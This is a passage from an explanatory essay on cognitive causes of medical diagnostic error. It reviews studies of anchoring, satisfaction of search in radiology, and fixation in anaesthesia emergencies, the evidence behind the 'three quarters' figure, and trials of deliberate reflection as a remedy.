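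The instructions may also have encouraged early stopping. Students had to imagine a busy emergency room with very little time left, work as quickly as possible, and remember that "the first impression is often correct". They read the same instructions for all three versions, so the instructions alone can't explain why an early detail sped them up. But the instructions gave students a reason to trust that detail once it had suggested a disease, and Al Essa and colleagues accept that this may have amplified the effect.

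They also concede that confirmation bias could shorten reading times. A student who suspects that the lawyer's cancer has returned might read the examination findings only to check whether they fit, which takes less time than working out what else they could mean. Reading times therefore can't show whether a student has stopped looking or is only checking whether the findings fit the suspected diagnosis.

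A fixed idea can also delay a diagnosis. In the pilot study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, interns reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of 67 sessions, after a median of about four minutes. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis. This is compatible with the students' faster reading, because the two studies timed different things. A doctor may read the first set of findings quickly, then spend several minutes treating the wrong disease before returning to them.

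### What residents look at when a colleague is wrong

An eye tracker can show which findings a doctor reads and how long the whole case takes. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 19 residents at a Rotterdam hospital as they diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case came with a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was correct in half the cases. The residents had no time limit and could see the whole case on one screen.

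In one case, a 32-year-old woman has abdominal pain that began around her navel and is moving to the lower right, which is typical of appendicitis. She is also having fertility treatment, which can enlarge the ovaries and make them twist more easily. The correct diagnosis is a twisted ovary. Before the experiment, two physicians marked the passages in each case that were relevant only to the correct diagnosis and those relevant only to the incorrect one. Staal and colleagues expected residents to look longer at passages that supported their own final answer.

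| Colleague's suggestion and resident's answer | Number of diagnoses | Time on findings for the correct diagnosis | Time on findings for the incorrect diagnosis | Time on the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion, correct answer | 64 | 4.0 s | 3.2 s | 69 s |
| Correct suggestion, wrong answer | 48 | 3.9 s | 3.4 s | 68 s |
| Incorrect suggestion, correct answer | 22 | 6.3 s | 2.8 s | 86 s |
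| Incorrect suggestion, wrong answer | 88 | 3.9 s | 2.5 s | 71 s |

Residents were right in 20% of cases when the suggestion was incorrect, compared with 57% when it was correct. In the 88 cases where they answered wrongly after an incorrect suggestion, they looked at the findings for the correct diagnosis for 3.9 seconds, almost exactly as long as residents who had received the correct suggestion and agreed with it. They did not look longer at the findings for the incorrect diagnosis, and they did not finish sooner. This counts against both early stopping and the chess account. The residents seem to have read the decisive findings and drawn the wrong conclusion, or no conclusion, from them.

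They were also as confident as residents who were right after a correct suggestion. Average confidence was 67% in both groups.

Only the residents who overcame an incorrect suggestion behaved differently. They spent about 50% longer on the findings for the correct diagnosis. They also seem to have spent longer on the whole case, as the competition account predicts, although they chose the correct diagnosis. Looking longer may have led them to it, but Staal and colleagues think it more likely that these residents already knew which findings mattered, because experts reading medical images also spend more time on the relevant areas. This explanation would support the view that errors come from missing knowledge.

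Twenty-two diagnoses is a small sample, and judging by the accuracy figures for individual cases, 14 of them came from four of the twelve cases. Staal and colleagues allowed for differences between cases in their analysis, but the wording of those four may have made residents look at them for longer.

The layout may also have hidden an effect on attention. In the example Staal and colleagues print, the colleague's suggestion comes at the end of the text, so a resident reading from top to bottom would have read the findings before reaching it. Al Essa's students who were given a late distracting finding were in a similar position, and they also read at normal speed. It is also hard to read a short text without looking at most of it, whereas a chess player can ignore a whole corner of the board.

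Every case in the experiment came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 88 errors the residents would have made without one. They may have made many of them anyway, since they were wrong 43% of the time even when a colleague had given them the answer.

### Satisfaction of search in radiology

Radiologists have argued since the 1960s about whether they stop searching too soon. A radiologist who finds one abnormality on an image becomes more likely to miss another. Early writers called this "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that radiologists stopped looking once they were satisfied with the first finding. That finding is usually real, so this isn't quite the Einstellung effect, but it raises the same question of whether doctors stop looking or look in the wrong place.

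*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) showed that the effect exists. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), the study used pairs of images that both showed the patient's original abnormality and were identical except that one also had an artificial lung nodule, a small round spot. Radiologists detected the original abnormality less accurately when the nodule was there. They could evidently see the abnormality, since they did better on the image without the nodule. This is the same logic as moving the bishop in the chess experiment.

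In a 1991 follow-up, Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent the same total time on images with and without a nodule. If they had stopped looking once they found a nodule, they should have finished those images sooner.

Eye tracking gave stronger evidence against early stopping. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists reading ten chest images, each with and without an added nodule. When the radiologists missed the original abnormality with the nodule present, they had looked at the area around it for 9.4 seconds, about as long as the 9.5 seconds they had looked before reporting it with the nodule absent. Like the misled residents in Rotterdam, they missed the answer despite looking in the right place for long enough.

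Radiologists can miss something they have looked at. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study by Kundel and Nodine, who sorted errors in the search for lung nodules into three kinds. In about 30% of errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer, and Kundel and Nodine assumed the radiologist had noticed the nodule and dismissed it.

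The cut-off time between not recognising an abnormality and dismissing it is somewhat arbitrary. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, report thresholds of 0.5 to 1 second, depending on the type of image. Adamo and colleagues object to any single figure, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

To avoid relying on a cut-off, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues asked 20 readers to say what they were looking at and what they found suspicious (*Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, 2000). In most of the errors that a nodule caused, readers seemed to have failed to recognize the abnormality, rather than calling it suspicious and then deciding against it. But talking aloud made the effect smaller, perhaps because readers searched more systematically, so the remaining errors may not have been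 typical.

A later experiment suggested that the problem was in deciding what to report. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but it did not affect how well they could tell images with those abnormalities from images without them, or how long they spent. When the researchers reanalysed the older studies, they found the same reluctance, along with the loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss of accuracy had disappeared, but they suggest that changes in training and practice may have contributed.

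Some results do suggest that the first abnormality holds the radiologist's attention. In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, Samuel and colleagues (1995) recorded the eye movements of eight radiologists and found the effect in the opposite direction, with an existing abnormality making them more likely to miss an added nodule. The radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed, but looked at them for long only when the image contained no other abnormality. Samuel and colleagues concluded that obvious abnormalities capture attention and make radiologists less vigilant. The radiologists also spent less time on images with two abnormalities, but Adamo and colleagues warn against reading much into this because each image had a 30-second limit, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of them.

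Abdominal imaging may offer another example. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues note in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* that radiologists report certain abnormalities outside the intestine less often in examinations that use a contrast dye, although those abnormalities are visible without it. Adamo and colleagues write that researchers have speculated that the dye draws attention to the bright areas and away from the rest.

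Laboratory experiments with simpler images give this account some support. Adamo and colleagues review a simulated baggage check in which people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike, such as two pistols. Finding one item seems to prepare people to see more of the same kind. But they still missed some identical items, so this can't fully explain the misses. In another experiment, people missed fewer second targets if the first one vanished from the screen once they had found it. The researchers' explanation was that the first target had been taking up working memory. An equally plausible explanation is that the first target stopped attracting people's eyes once it was gone.

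### New evidence for early stopping

By the 2010s, many researchers no longer saw early stopping as the main explanation. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Berbaum's group had shown the idea to be wrong, though its name was still in use.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) think that researchers dismissed the idea that doctors stop looking too early prematurely, because most of them measured the total time spent on an image instead of the time spent on the parts without the first finding. A radiologist who finds a nodule has to examine and report it, so if the total time stays the same, less is left for the rest of the image. They cite a 2013 study of chest CT scans, which show the body in a series of slices. Readers, mostly radiologists in training, spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices containing an added nodule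 and about 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so the total hardly changed.

Hollingworth and colleagues measured searching time separately by asking people to find "ghosts", or semi-transparent faces, in photographs of forests and jungles. Some faces were obvious and others well camouflaged, and each photograph contained none, one or two. The researchers also made copies of each two-face photograph with one face removed. Participants clicked on every face they found and then ended the search themselves, but they had to average no more than 30 seconds per photograph.

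| | 60 members of the public | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the camouflaged face when it was alone | 58% | 69% |
| Found it when there was also an obvious face | 48% | 50% |
| Time before giving up, having found nothing | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, having found only the obvious face | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

Both groups gave up sooner after finding the obvious face. The radiologists' 21.2 seconds includes the time they took to report that face, so they searched for less than that. Members of the public who gave up sooner after finding an obvious face also tended to lose more accuracy, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). The researchers could not test this in the radiologists because a programming error had lost some of their response times.

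This is the clearest evidence for early stopping, but the participants may have had a good reason to stop. In the main experiment, a third of the photographs with an obvious face also had a camouflaged one, compared with half of those without an obvious face. Nobody told the participants these proportions, but anyone who sensed them would be right to search longer after finding no obvious face. A radiologist could make a similar judgement if second abnormalities are uncommon, although missing one can do far more harm than missing a camouflaged face.

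The task also differs from a radiologist's work, since radiologists have no special training in finding faces among trees. The researchers recruited only 18 radiologists, fewer than half the number they had calculated they would need. Hollingworth and colleagues say experiments with radiologists and medical images are needed to prove the same cause in radiology. They also think early stopping probably acts alongside the other causes.

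### How the results fit together

Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. Al Essa's instructions urged students to hurry, and Hollingworth and colleagues set a deadline. Staal and colleagues set no time limit, and the residents they misled worked for as long as the others. The deadline can't be the whole explanation, though, because members of the public used only about 19 of their 30 seconds per photograph on average. A first idea may reduce how much searching seems worthwhile, especially to people who already want to finish.

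Competition has the least support as a cause of error. Al Essa's students read faster when the distracting finding came first, and in Staal's experiment the residents who corrected the mistake were the ones who showed signs of a longer struggle. Samuel's eye tracking partly supports the chess account, but the residents and most of the radiologists did not neglect the decisive finding as the chess players neglected the important squares.

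Many diagnostic errors therefore seem to happen after the doctor has seen the relevant evidence. A doctor who misses a leaking aorta, for example, has probably read the low blood pressure on the chart and explained it away.

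## How often does it happen in real practice?

In an experiment, the researcher supplies the misleading idea, so the results cannot show how often such ideas mislead doctors at work. To find out, researchers have searched hospital records and reviewed errors that doctors had already made. The records cover thousands of patients but contain little about what the doctor was thinking. When researchers review errors, they examine the doctor's reasoning closely, but only in cases that went wrong.

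### Breathless patients with heart failure

The best field evidence comes from emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Worsening heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a blood clot in the lung.

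Before the doctor sees the patient, a nurse types in a reason for the visit, based on what the patient says. Most notes gave only the symptom, but in 4,392 visits (4.1%) the note also mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). Every patient in the study had already been diagnosed with heart failure, so the diagnosis was already in the patient's record, but the note put it where the doctor would see it first.

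| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days of the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot, and took 15 minutes longer to test the patients they did test. These figures compare visits to the same doctor and adjust for differences in the patients' age, medical history and other factors.

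About the same proportion of patients in each group had a clot diagnosed within 30 days. Ly and colleagues assume that these clots were already causing the breathlessness at the first visit. If so, the two groups were about equally likely to have a clot at that visit, but doctors found the clots later when the note mentioned heart failure. In the raw numbers, doctors found 2 of 43 clots (5%) during the emergency visit when the note mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 (21%) when it didn't.

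Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the comparison is between visits to the same doctors. They tested more when the note didn't mention heart failure, so they evidently knew that a clot can make such a patient breathless. This is close to the two-part test for an Einstellung effect, except that no doctor saw the same patient with both kinds of note.

### Were the patients different?

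Nurses don't mention heart failure at random, and the two groups of patients differed in ways that matter.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above 100 | 13.7% | 21.2% |
| Low blood oxygen | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| Cancer diagnosis in the past six months | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 51.7% | 69.1% |
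| Hospital stay for heart failure in the past year | 43.6% | 25.5% |

Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had fewer of the usual warning signs of a clot, such as a fast pulse, and more of them had recently been in hospital with heart failure, so even an unbiased doctor would have tested fewer of them. But allowing for these differences only reduced the gap in testing from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points. A smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results.

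The records lacked other details that a doctor could see. A patient who coughs up blood is more likely to have a clot, while swelling in both legs points towards heart failure. The nurse may also have known that a patient kept coming back with the same problem.

The 30-day figures are the best answer to this objection. If such details had given doctors good reason to test less, fewer clots should have turned up later, and that didn't happen. But the group whose notes mentioned heart failure had only 43 clots, so the estimate is imprecise. Their true risk could have been anywhere from about a fifth lower than the other group's to a third higher, and a risk a fifth lower would justify some of the reduction in testing. Some clots may also have formed after the visit, for example during a hospital stay for heart failure, so the emergency doctor didn't miss those.

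Ly and colleagues also accept that the doctors may have been responding to the patient instead of the note. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same. Whether the idea came from the patient or the note matters to a hospital deciding whether to change its check-in notes, but it matters less to the question of whether a first idea affects what a doctor does next. The man with the leaking aorta also supplied the misleading idea himself when he said the pain felt like the last time.

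It is harder to say which bias is at work. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song agree that earlier research on anchoring used numbers rather than diagnoses as anchors, and that controlled experiments would be useful. The records show which tests doctors ordered, but not whether a doctor who didn't test for a clot had considered one and dismissed it or never thought of it. Skipping the test wasn't necessarily a mistake, since only about one in ninety patients had a clot.

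An earlier study by Ly, using the same hospital system's records, found the opposite effect. Doctors who had recently had a patient with a lung clot tested more of their later patients for one. Whatever is on a doctor's mind seems able to raise or lower testing.

### Where the "three quarters" figure comes from

Articles on diagnostic error often state that faulty thinking contributes to about three quarters of errors in internal medicine. The figure usually comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, for which Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine). The errors came to light through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' own quality checks, and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 of those patients died.

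The researchers read the records of each case and, where possible, interviewed those involved. They sorted the causes into cognitive faults, system faults (such as poor communication or inefficient procedures) and "no fault". Cognitive faults contributed to 74 of the 100 cases and system faults to 65. Seven cases involved no fault, so 46 must have had both kinds, 28 only cognitive faults and 19 only system faults. In the 93 cases with a fault, the researchers counted 548 factors, or nearly six per case.

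Premature closure was the most common single cause of error. Graber and colleagues found that few errors came from faulty or inadequate knowledge. Mithoowani, Toma and colleagues add in *To Err is Human* that the knowledge gaps mostly involved rare conditions.

Graber's 74% counts cognitive faults, a category wider than bias. It includes failing to perceive a finding and not knowing enough, and a cognitive fault was often only one of several causes of an error. Some later writers have turned the figure into a stronger claim about bias. *You Only Find What You Look for*, a case report from the COVID-19 pandemic, attributes close to 75% of diagnostic errors in internal medicine to cognitive biases. Mithoowani and colleagues repeat the 74% correctly, and still list how large an effect bias has in actual practice as an unanswered question.

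The figure also may not hold for diagnostic errors in general, because the way the 100 cases were found makes them an unrepresentative sample. *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy* reports that the autopsy rate in the United States had fallen to about 5% for deaths that needed no legal investigation, and that doctors may have chosen the cases most likely to reveal something unexpected. People who report errors voluntarily probably pick memorable ones.

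Like Groopman's stories, the 100 cases include no correct diagnoses for comparison. Doctors stop considering alternatives with nearly every patient, usually because they have the right answer, and we can't tell from these cases how often doctors stopped just as early and were right.

### Reviewers who know how the case ended

Graber and colleagues knew that every diagnosis they reviewed was wrong. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested whether this bias affects how doctors judge each other's reasoning. The researchers included Geoff Norman, the leading advocate of the knowledge view.

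They recruited 37 physicians who belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine and were presumably more familiar with cognitive biases than most. Each read eight ambiguous cases describing how a doctor had worked towards a diagnosis, and picked out the biases they saw from a list. Half the cases ended by implying that the doctor had been right, and the other half implied that the doctor had been wrong.

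The physicians named an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the case ended badly. They barely agreed on which biases were present. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

This is a serious problem for any study that counts biases in cases already known to have gone wrong. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* reviewed 30 misdiagnosed emergency patients and found 168 instances of bias, between five and six per patient. Anchoring was the most common, appearing in 16 of the 30 cases, while premature closure appeared in only 10. Emergency medicine may really differ from internal medicine here. But if experts can't agree on which bias they are looking at, the difference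 between the two rankings may have more to do with how the reviewers classified the cases than with how the doctors reasoned.

Zwaan's results are weaker evidence against the 74% figure than they seem. Her physicians read short descriptions that the researchers had made ambiguous, so there may have been no clear bias to agree on. Graber's team had full records and some interviews, and deciding whether a case involved any cognitive fault is easier than deciding which one. Even if hindsight had doubled the number of faults they found, removing the extra ones would not halve the 74%, because a case counts if it contains a single cognitive fault. The claim that premature closure was the most common cause is more open to doubt, because it depends on telling one fault from another.

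Hindsight also can't explain the results from the veterans' hospitals, because Ly and colleagues compared what doctors had ordered and when, which didn't require anyone to judge whether a doctor's reasoning was biased.

### Fixation during an emergency

Fixation errors, in which a team persists with an approach despite growing signs that it is wrong, are well known in anaesthesia. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) connects them with the puzzles psychologists use to get people stuck in the laboratory. The best-known case is the death of Elaine Bromiley.

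Elaine Bromiley was 37 when she went into a private clinic in England for routine sinus surgery on 29 March 2005. According to *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005), once she was under anaesthetic, the team could not insert the mask meant to keep her airway open and could hardly get any air into her lungs. Her blood oxygen saturation fell to 40%, when a healthy person's is above 95%. The team then tried to pass a tube down her windpipe but could not see her larynx.

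Anaesthetists call this situation "can't intubate, can't ventilate". According to the case summary in RCEMLearning's *Elaine Bromiley Case*, the team did not follow the existing guidelines for it. They spent too long trying to insert the tube when they should have found another way to get oxygen into her, such as cutting an opening into her windpipe. Two consultant anaesthetists and a consultant surgeon were present. Some of the nurses recognised the emergency but could not make themselves heard. Bromiley suffered severe brain damage and never regained consciousness. Doctors withdrew life support, and she died on 11 April, as her husband, Martin Bromiley, recounts in *The husband's story*.

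The doctors in this case fixated on a course of action, not a diagnosis. They kept repeating a procedure that nearly always works, although a better option was available that they must have learned about. Luchins's participants similarly kept trying the formula on a problem it could not solve. In *Fixation error*, a general practitioner's account of the case, Khan (2025) says that Bromiley's death "wasn't a failure of knowledge or equipment".

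There are other possible explanations besides the Einstellung effect. *Just a routine operation* (2016) lists failures in communication, leadership and prioritization. The doctors may also have thought of cutting into the windpipe but hesitated because it is a drastic step in a healthy woman having a minor operation. We can't tell from a single case which of these mattered most.

The death of Glenda Logsdail, a 61-year-old patient at Milton Keynes University Hospital, involved a wrong diagnosis. She needed an operation for septic appendicitis, and the breathing tube went into her gullet instead of her windpipe. As her condition worsened, the anaesthetist believed she was having a severe allergic reaction to a drug, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Doctor tells inquest breathing tube mistake was ‘grave error’*. A senior colleague arrived 15 minutes after the emergency began and spotted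 the misplaced tube, but Logsdail already had irreversible brain damage.

A monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which can reveal a misplaced tube, was running the whole time. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation* reports that the coroner criticised the fixation on an allergic reaction and the "chaos and panic" in the room. The senior doctor who found the problem, like Alter's colleague in the aspirin case, had not spent the preceding minutes treating something else.

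Both deaths are easy to judge in hindsight. Martin Bromiley, an airline captain, titled one article about his wife's case *I wouldn't have done what they did*, and he urges professionals to question their assumptions about how they would perform in such a crisis. The chess experts were similarly overconfident about other people's performance when they predicted that most Masters would find the short checkmate.

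### Putting a number on it

The two deaths show that experienced doctors can become fixated with fatal results, but not how often it happens. Graber's figures don't provide a rate either, because they describe only errors. NEJM Clinician reports that autopsies have found diagnostic error rates of 10% to 15%. Those rates can't reliably be combined with Graber's figures to estimate how often faulty thinking leads to a wrong diagnosis, because patients who die and have an autopsy are unlike most patients, and Graber's cases came partly from other sources. Many of the cognitive faults also had nothing to do with a first diagnosis.

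The veterans' records allow a rough estimate for one disease. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors found two of the 43 clots during the emergency visit. They would have found about nine if they had found clots as often as they did when the note didn't mention heart failure. That makes seven delayed diagnoses in 4,392 visits, or about one in 600. In the whole study, doctors diagnosed 891 clots only after the emergency visit, so the notes would account for less than 1% of the delays. Ly and colleagues also think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

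This estimate covers only the additional effect of the note. A doctor whose patient's note said just "shortness of breath" could still open the record, see heart failure and think of it first. Doctors in that group missed 79% of the clots during the emergency visit. The same first idea may have caused some of those delays, but the difficulty of telling a clot from heart failure may have too. Ly and colleagues also don't know whether the patients with delayed diagnoses fared any worse.

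A hospital could get a better answer by randomizing whether each note mentions a known disease or only the symptom. If the differences are as large as Ly and colleagues found, a trial would need roughly 730 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in testing, and about 11,000 to detect the difference in clots found during the visit.

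## What protects against it: experience, reflection or knowledge?

The two views predict different remedies. If a doctor explains away a low blood pressure because they are fixed on their first diagnosis, a second, more critical look should help. If the doctor doesn't know what the low blood pressure means, a second look will probably lead to the same conclusion, and the doctor needs teaching. The knowledge view also predicts that experience protects against the effect, as it seemed to among the stronger chess players. Trials of these remedies therefore test the two views, although nearly all used written cases and many participants were students or residents.

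### Experience

Some of the best-known evidence suggests that experience makes doctors easier to mislead. For *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) recruited 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different cause. Finally, they reassessed those four using a reflective procedure.

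| Average score out of 4 | Cases like an earlier one | Other cases | Cases like an earlier one, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on cases that resembled an earlier one, and gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often as when they had not seen the earlier case. The first-year residents did better on such cases. Perhaps they relied less on remembered patients, but with 18 people in each group and p-values of 0.03 and 0.046, either result could be due to chance. Reuters Health reported the experiment as *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), an overstated headline, since the "more seasoned" doctors had one extra year of training.

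The bias is also hard to produce reliably. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014), 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about, and 0.70 on cases that resembled one they hadn't. But *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used Mamede's method with 117 residents and found no significant bias.

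Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) compared more and less experienced physicians in *Swapping Horses Midstream*. The more experienced group had attended medical school between 1960 and 1987, and the less experienced group between 1996 and 2001. The researchers showed 256 practising physicians a video of a patient with possible coronary heart disease, and asked for a diagnosis midway and again at the end. The patient also had stomach and stress-related symptoms, according to a summary on ALiEM, an emergency medicine education site. Midway through, 66% of the more experienced group and 55% of the less experienced group had the correct diagnosis.

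The less experienced physicians changed their minds more often, but the changes did not help them. According to ALiEM, they were more likely to abandon heart disease after correctly choosing it. Physicians in both groups who started with a wrong diagnosis switched to the right one about equally often. In this case, the experienced physicians kept their first diagnosis more often because it was more often correct, and there was no sign that they found a wrong one harder to abandon.

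Whether experience protects against the effect may depend on the case. An earlier experiment by Eva's group found that experienced physicians were prone to choose a wrong diagnosis when its features were presented first. Experience seems to give doctors better first ideas, but it's much less clear that it helps them abandon a bad one.

Eva and colleagues also found that physicians who considered more diagnoses, or wanted more information, were no more likely to change their minds. How certain they had been midway made no difference either. Kourtidis and colleagues later found that certainty did matter in physicians who diagnosed three different types of patient.

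Specialists can revise a first diagnosis when they learn more. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (2013), Bass, Geddes and colleagues asked nine kidney specialists and six residents to diagnose ten cases from the opening of each, then had them analyse the rest of the case in a structured way. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66% and the residents' from 40% to 70%. Much of that gain presumably came from the additional findings, but no group received those findings without the structured analysis, so the experiment can't show what the analysis added.

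### Deliberate reflection

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who work on medical education in Rotterdam, developed a procedure called deliberate reflection for checking a first diagnosis. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Teach Reflective Reasoning in General-Practice Training*, set out its steps:

1. Read the case and write down the most likely diagnosis.
2. Go back to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis.
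3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings you would expect if it were true but that are missing.
5. Name an alternative, supposing the first diagnosis turned out to be wrong, and make the same three lists for it. Add a third diagnosis if possible.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood.

For the man with pain in his left side, the lists might look like this.

| | Kidney stone | Leaking aorta |
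|---|---|---|
| Findings for | Sudden pain on one side, two earlier stones, "feels like the last time" | Sudden pain, fainting, low blood pressure, a smoker aged 68 |
| Findings against | Fainting, low blood pressure | None so far |
| Expected but missing | Blood in the urine | A pulsing mass in the abdomen, but nobody has felt for one |

The last row is probably the hardest to fill in without a prompt. A low blood pressure is written on the chart, but a doctor has to know that stones usually cause blood in the urine to notice that there is none.

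In the 2010 experiment, reflection raised the second-year residents' score on the misleading cases from 1.55 to 2.03, which recovered about three quarters of the gap between those cases and the others. But the first-year residents also improved, from 2.03 to 2.31, although the earlier cases had not misled them, so reflection seems to have helped with difficult cases in general. The experiment also had no group that looked at the cases again without reflecting, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try.

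A trial in dermatology has the same gap. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Moura, Costa Filho and colleagues asked 61 final-year medical students to diagnose 12 cases. After giving a first diagnosis, some students followed the reflection procedure while the others did an unrelated task to fill the time. Those who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for the others. They were not significantly more confident, and their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right.

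### A second look with and without instructions

In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tested the effect of a second look by itself. Their 167 participants had just taken the 2018 Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. Each diagnosed eight difficult written cases as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy, then saw each case again before giving a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four instructions for the second look.

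| Instruction for the second look | First diagnosis (0 to 1) | Final diagnosis | Time on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 s |
| List findings for the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 s |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 s |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 s |
| All physicians | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 s |

Accuracy improved overall by roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every 25 difficult cases, and the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they gained. If doctors err because they overlook contrary evidence, those who had to write it down should have gained the most, but the group that listed supporting findings gained at least as much. However, each group had only about 40 physicians, so the trial could have missed a modest difference between instructions. The group with no instructions improved by only 0.02, which gives little reason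 to think that instructions are useless.

Mamede and colleagues report that the full procedure had raised accuracy by 40% or more in earlier studies of complex cases. Participants in those studies also had to name alternative diagnoses and analyse each one, which took five to seven minutes per case. The researchers concede that this is too long for ordinary practice.

They also try to explain why other trials found no benefit from careful thought, such as the Canadian one in which residents told to be thorough did no better than those told to hurry. They think reflection helps when a doctor has already committed to a diagnosis and goes back to look for mistakes. A doctor told to be careful from the start has nothing specific to check. This explanation is plausible and fits the difference between the Canadian and Swiss results, but it can't account for the next trial.

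### When reflection did not help

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Dublin on four written cases. One group gave only a first impression. The other two groups wrote down a first diagnosis and then followed a guided reflection procedure, which asked one group for two alternative diagnoses and the other for six.

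| | First impression only | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 47% | 70% | 72% |

Students who reflected kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Lambe and colleagues counted 70 changes, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Their count includes no changes from one wrong diagnosis to another, which surely occurred, so the true rate may be a little below 83%.

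The last row of the table matters most for the dispute. In nearly three out of ten cases, a student wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose a different one, so the first diagnosis had not kept the student from thinking of the right answer. Either the students lacked the knowledge to tell which disease fitted better, or their first diagnosis distorted how they weighed the findings. Changes from a correct first diagnosis to a wrong one favour the lack of knowledge as the explanation, because a student fixated on a first diagnosis wouldn't abandon it when it was correct.

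Some psychologists had worried that asking for many alternatives could backfire, because someone who struggles to think of a sixth may conclude that there are few good ones and become more confident in the first. That didn't happen here, but students asked for six alternatives came up with only about three on average, and asking for the longer list brought no benefit.

The trial doesn't directly test the Einstellung effect, since the researchers didn't plant a misleading detail and then remove it. They also gave all the students the same total time, so some of those with six alternatives may have rushed. Still, the results are consistent with the 2012 experiment, in which reflection helped residents but not students without clinical training. Moura's final-year students did benefit, perhaps because they knew more about the skin diseases in question.

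Reflection doesn't always help qualified doctors either. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a review, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which recent exposure led residents to misdiagnose cases involving dengue fever. Reflecting on the cases did not always correct the errors.

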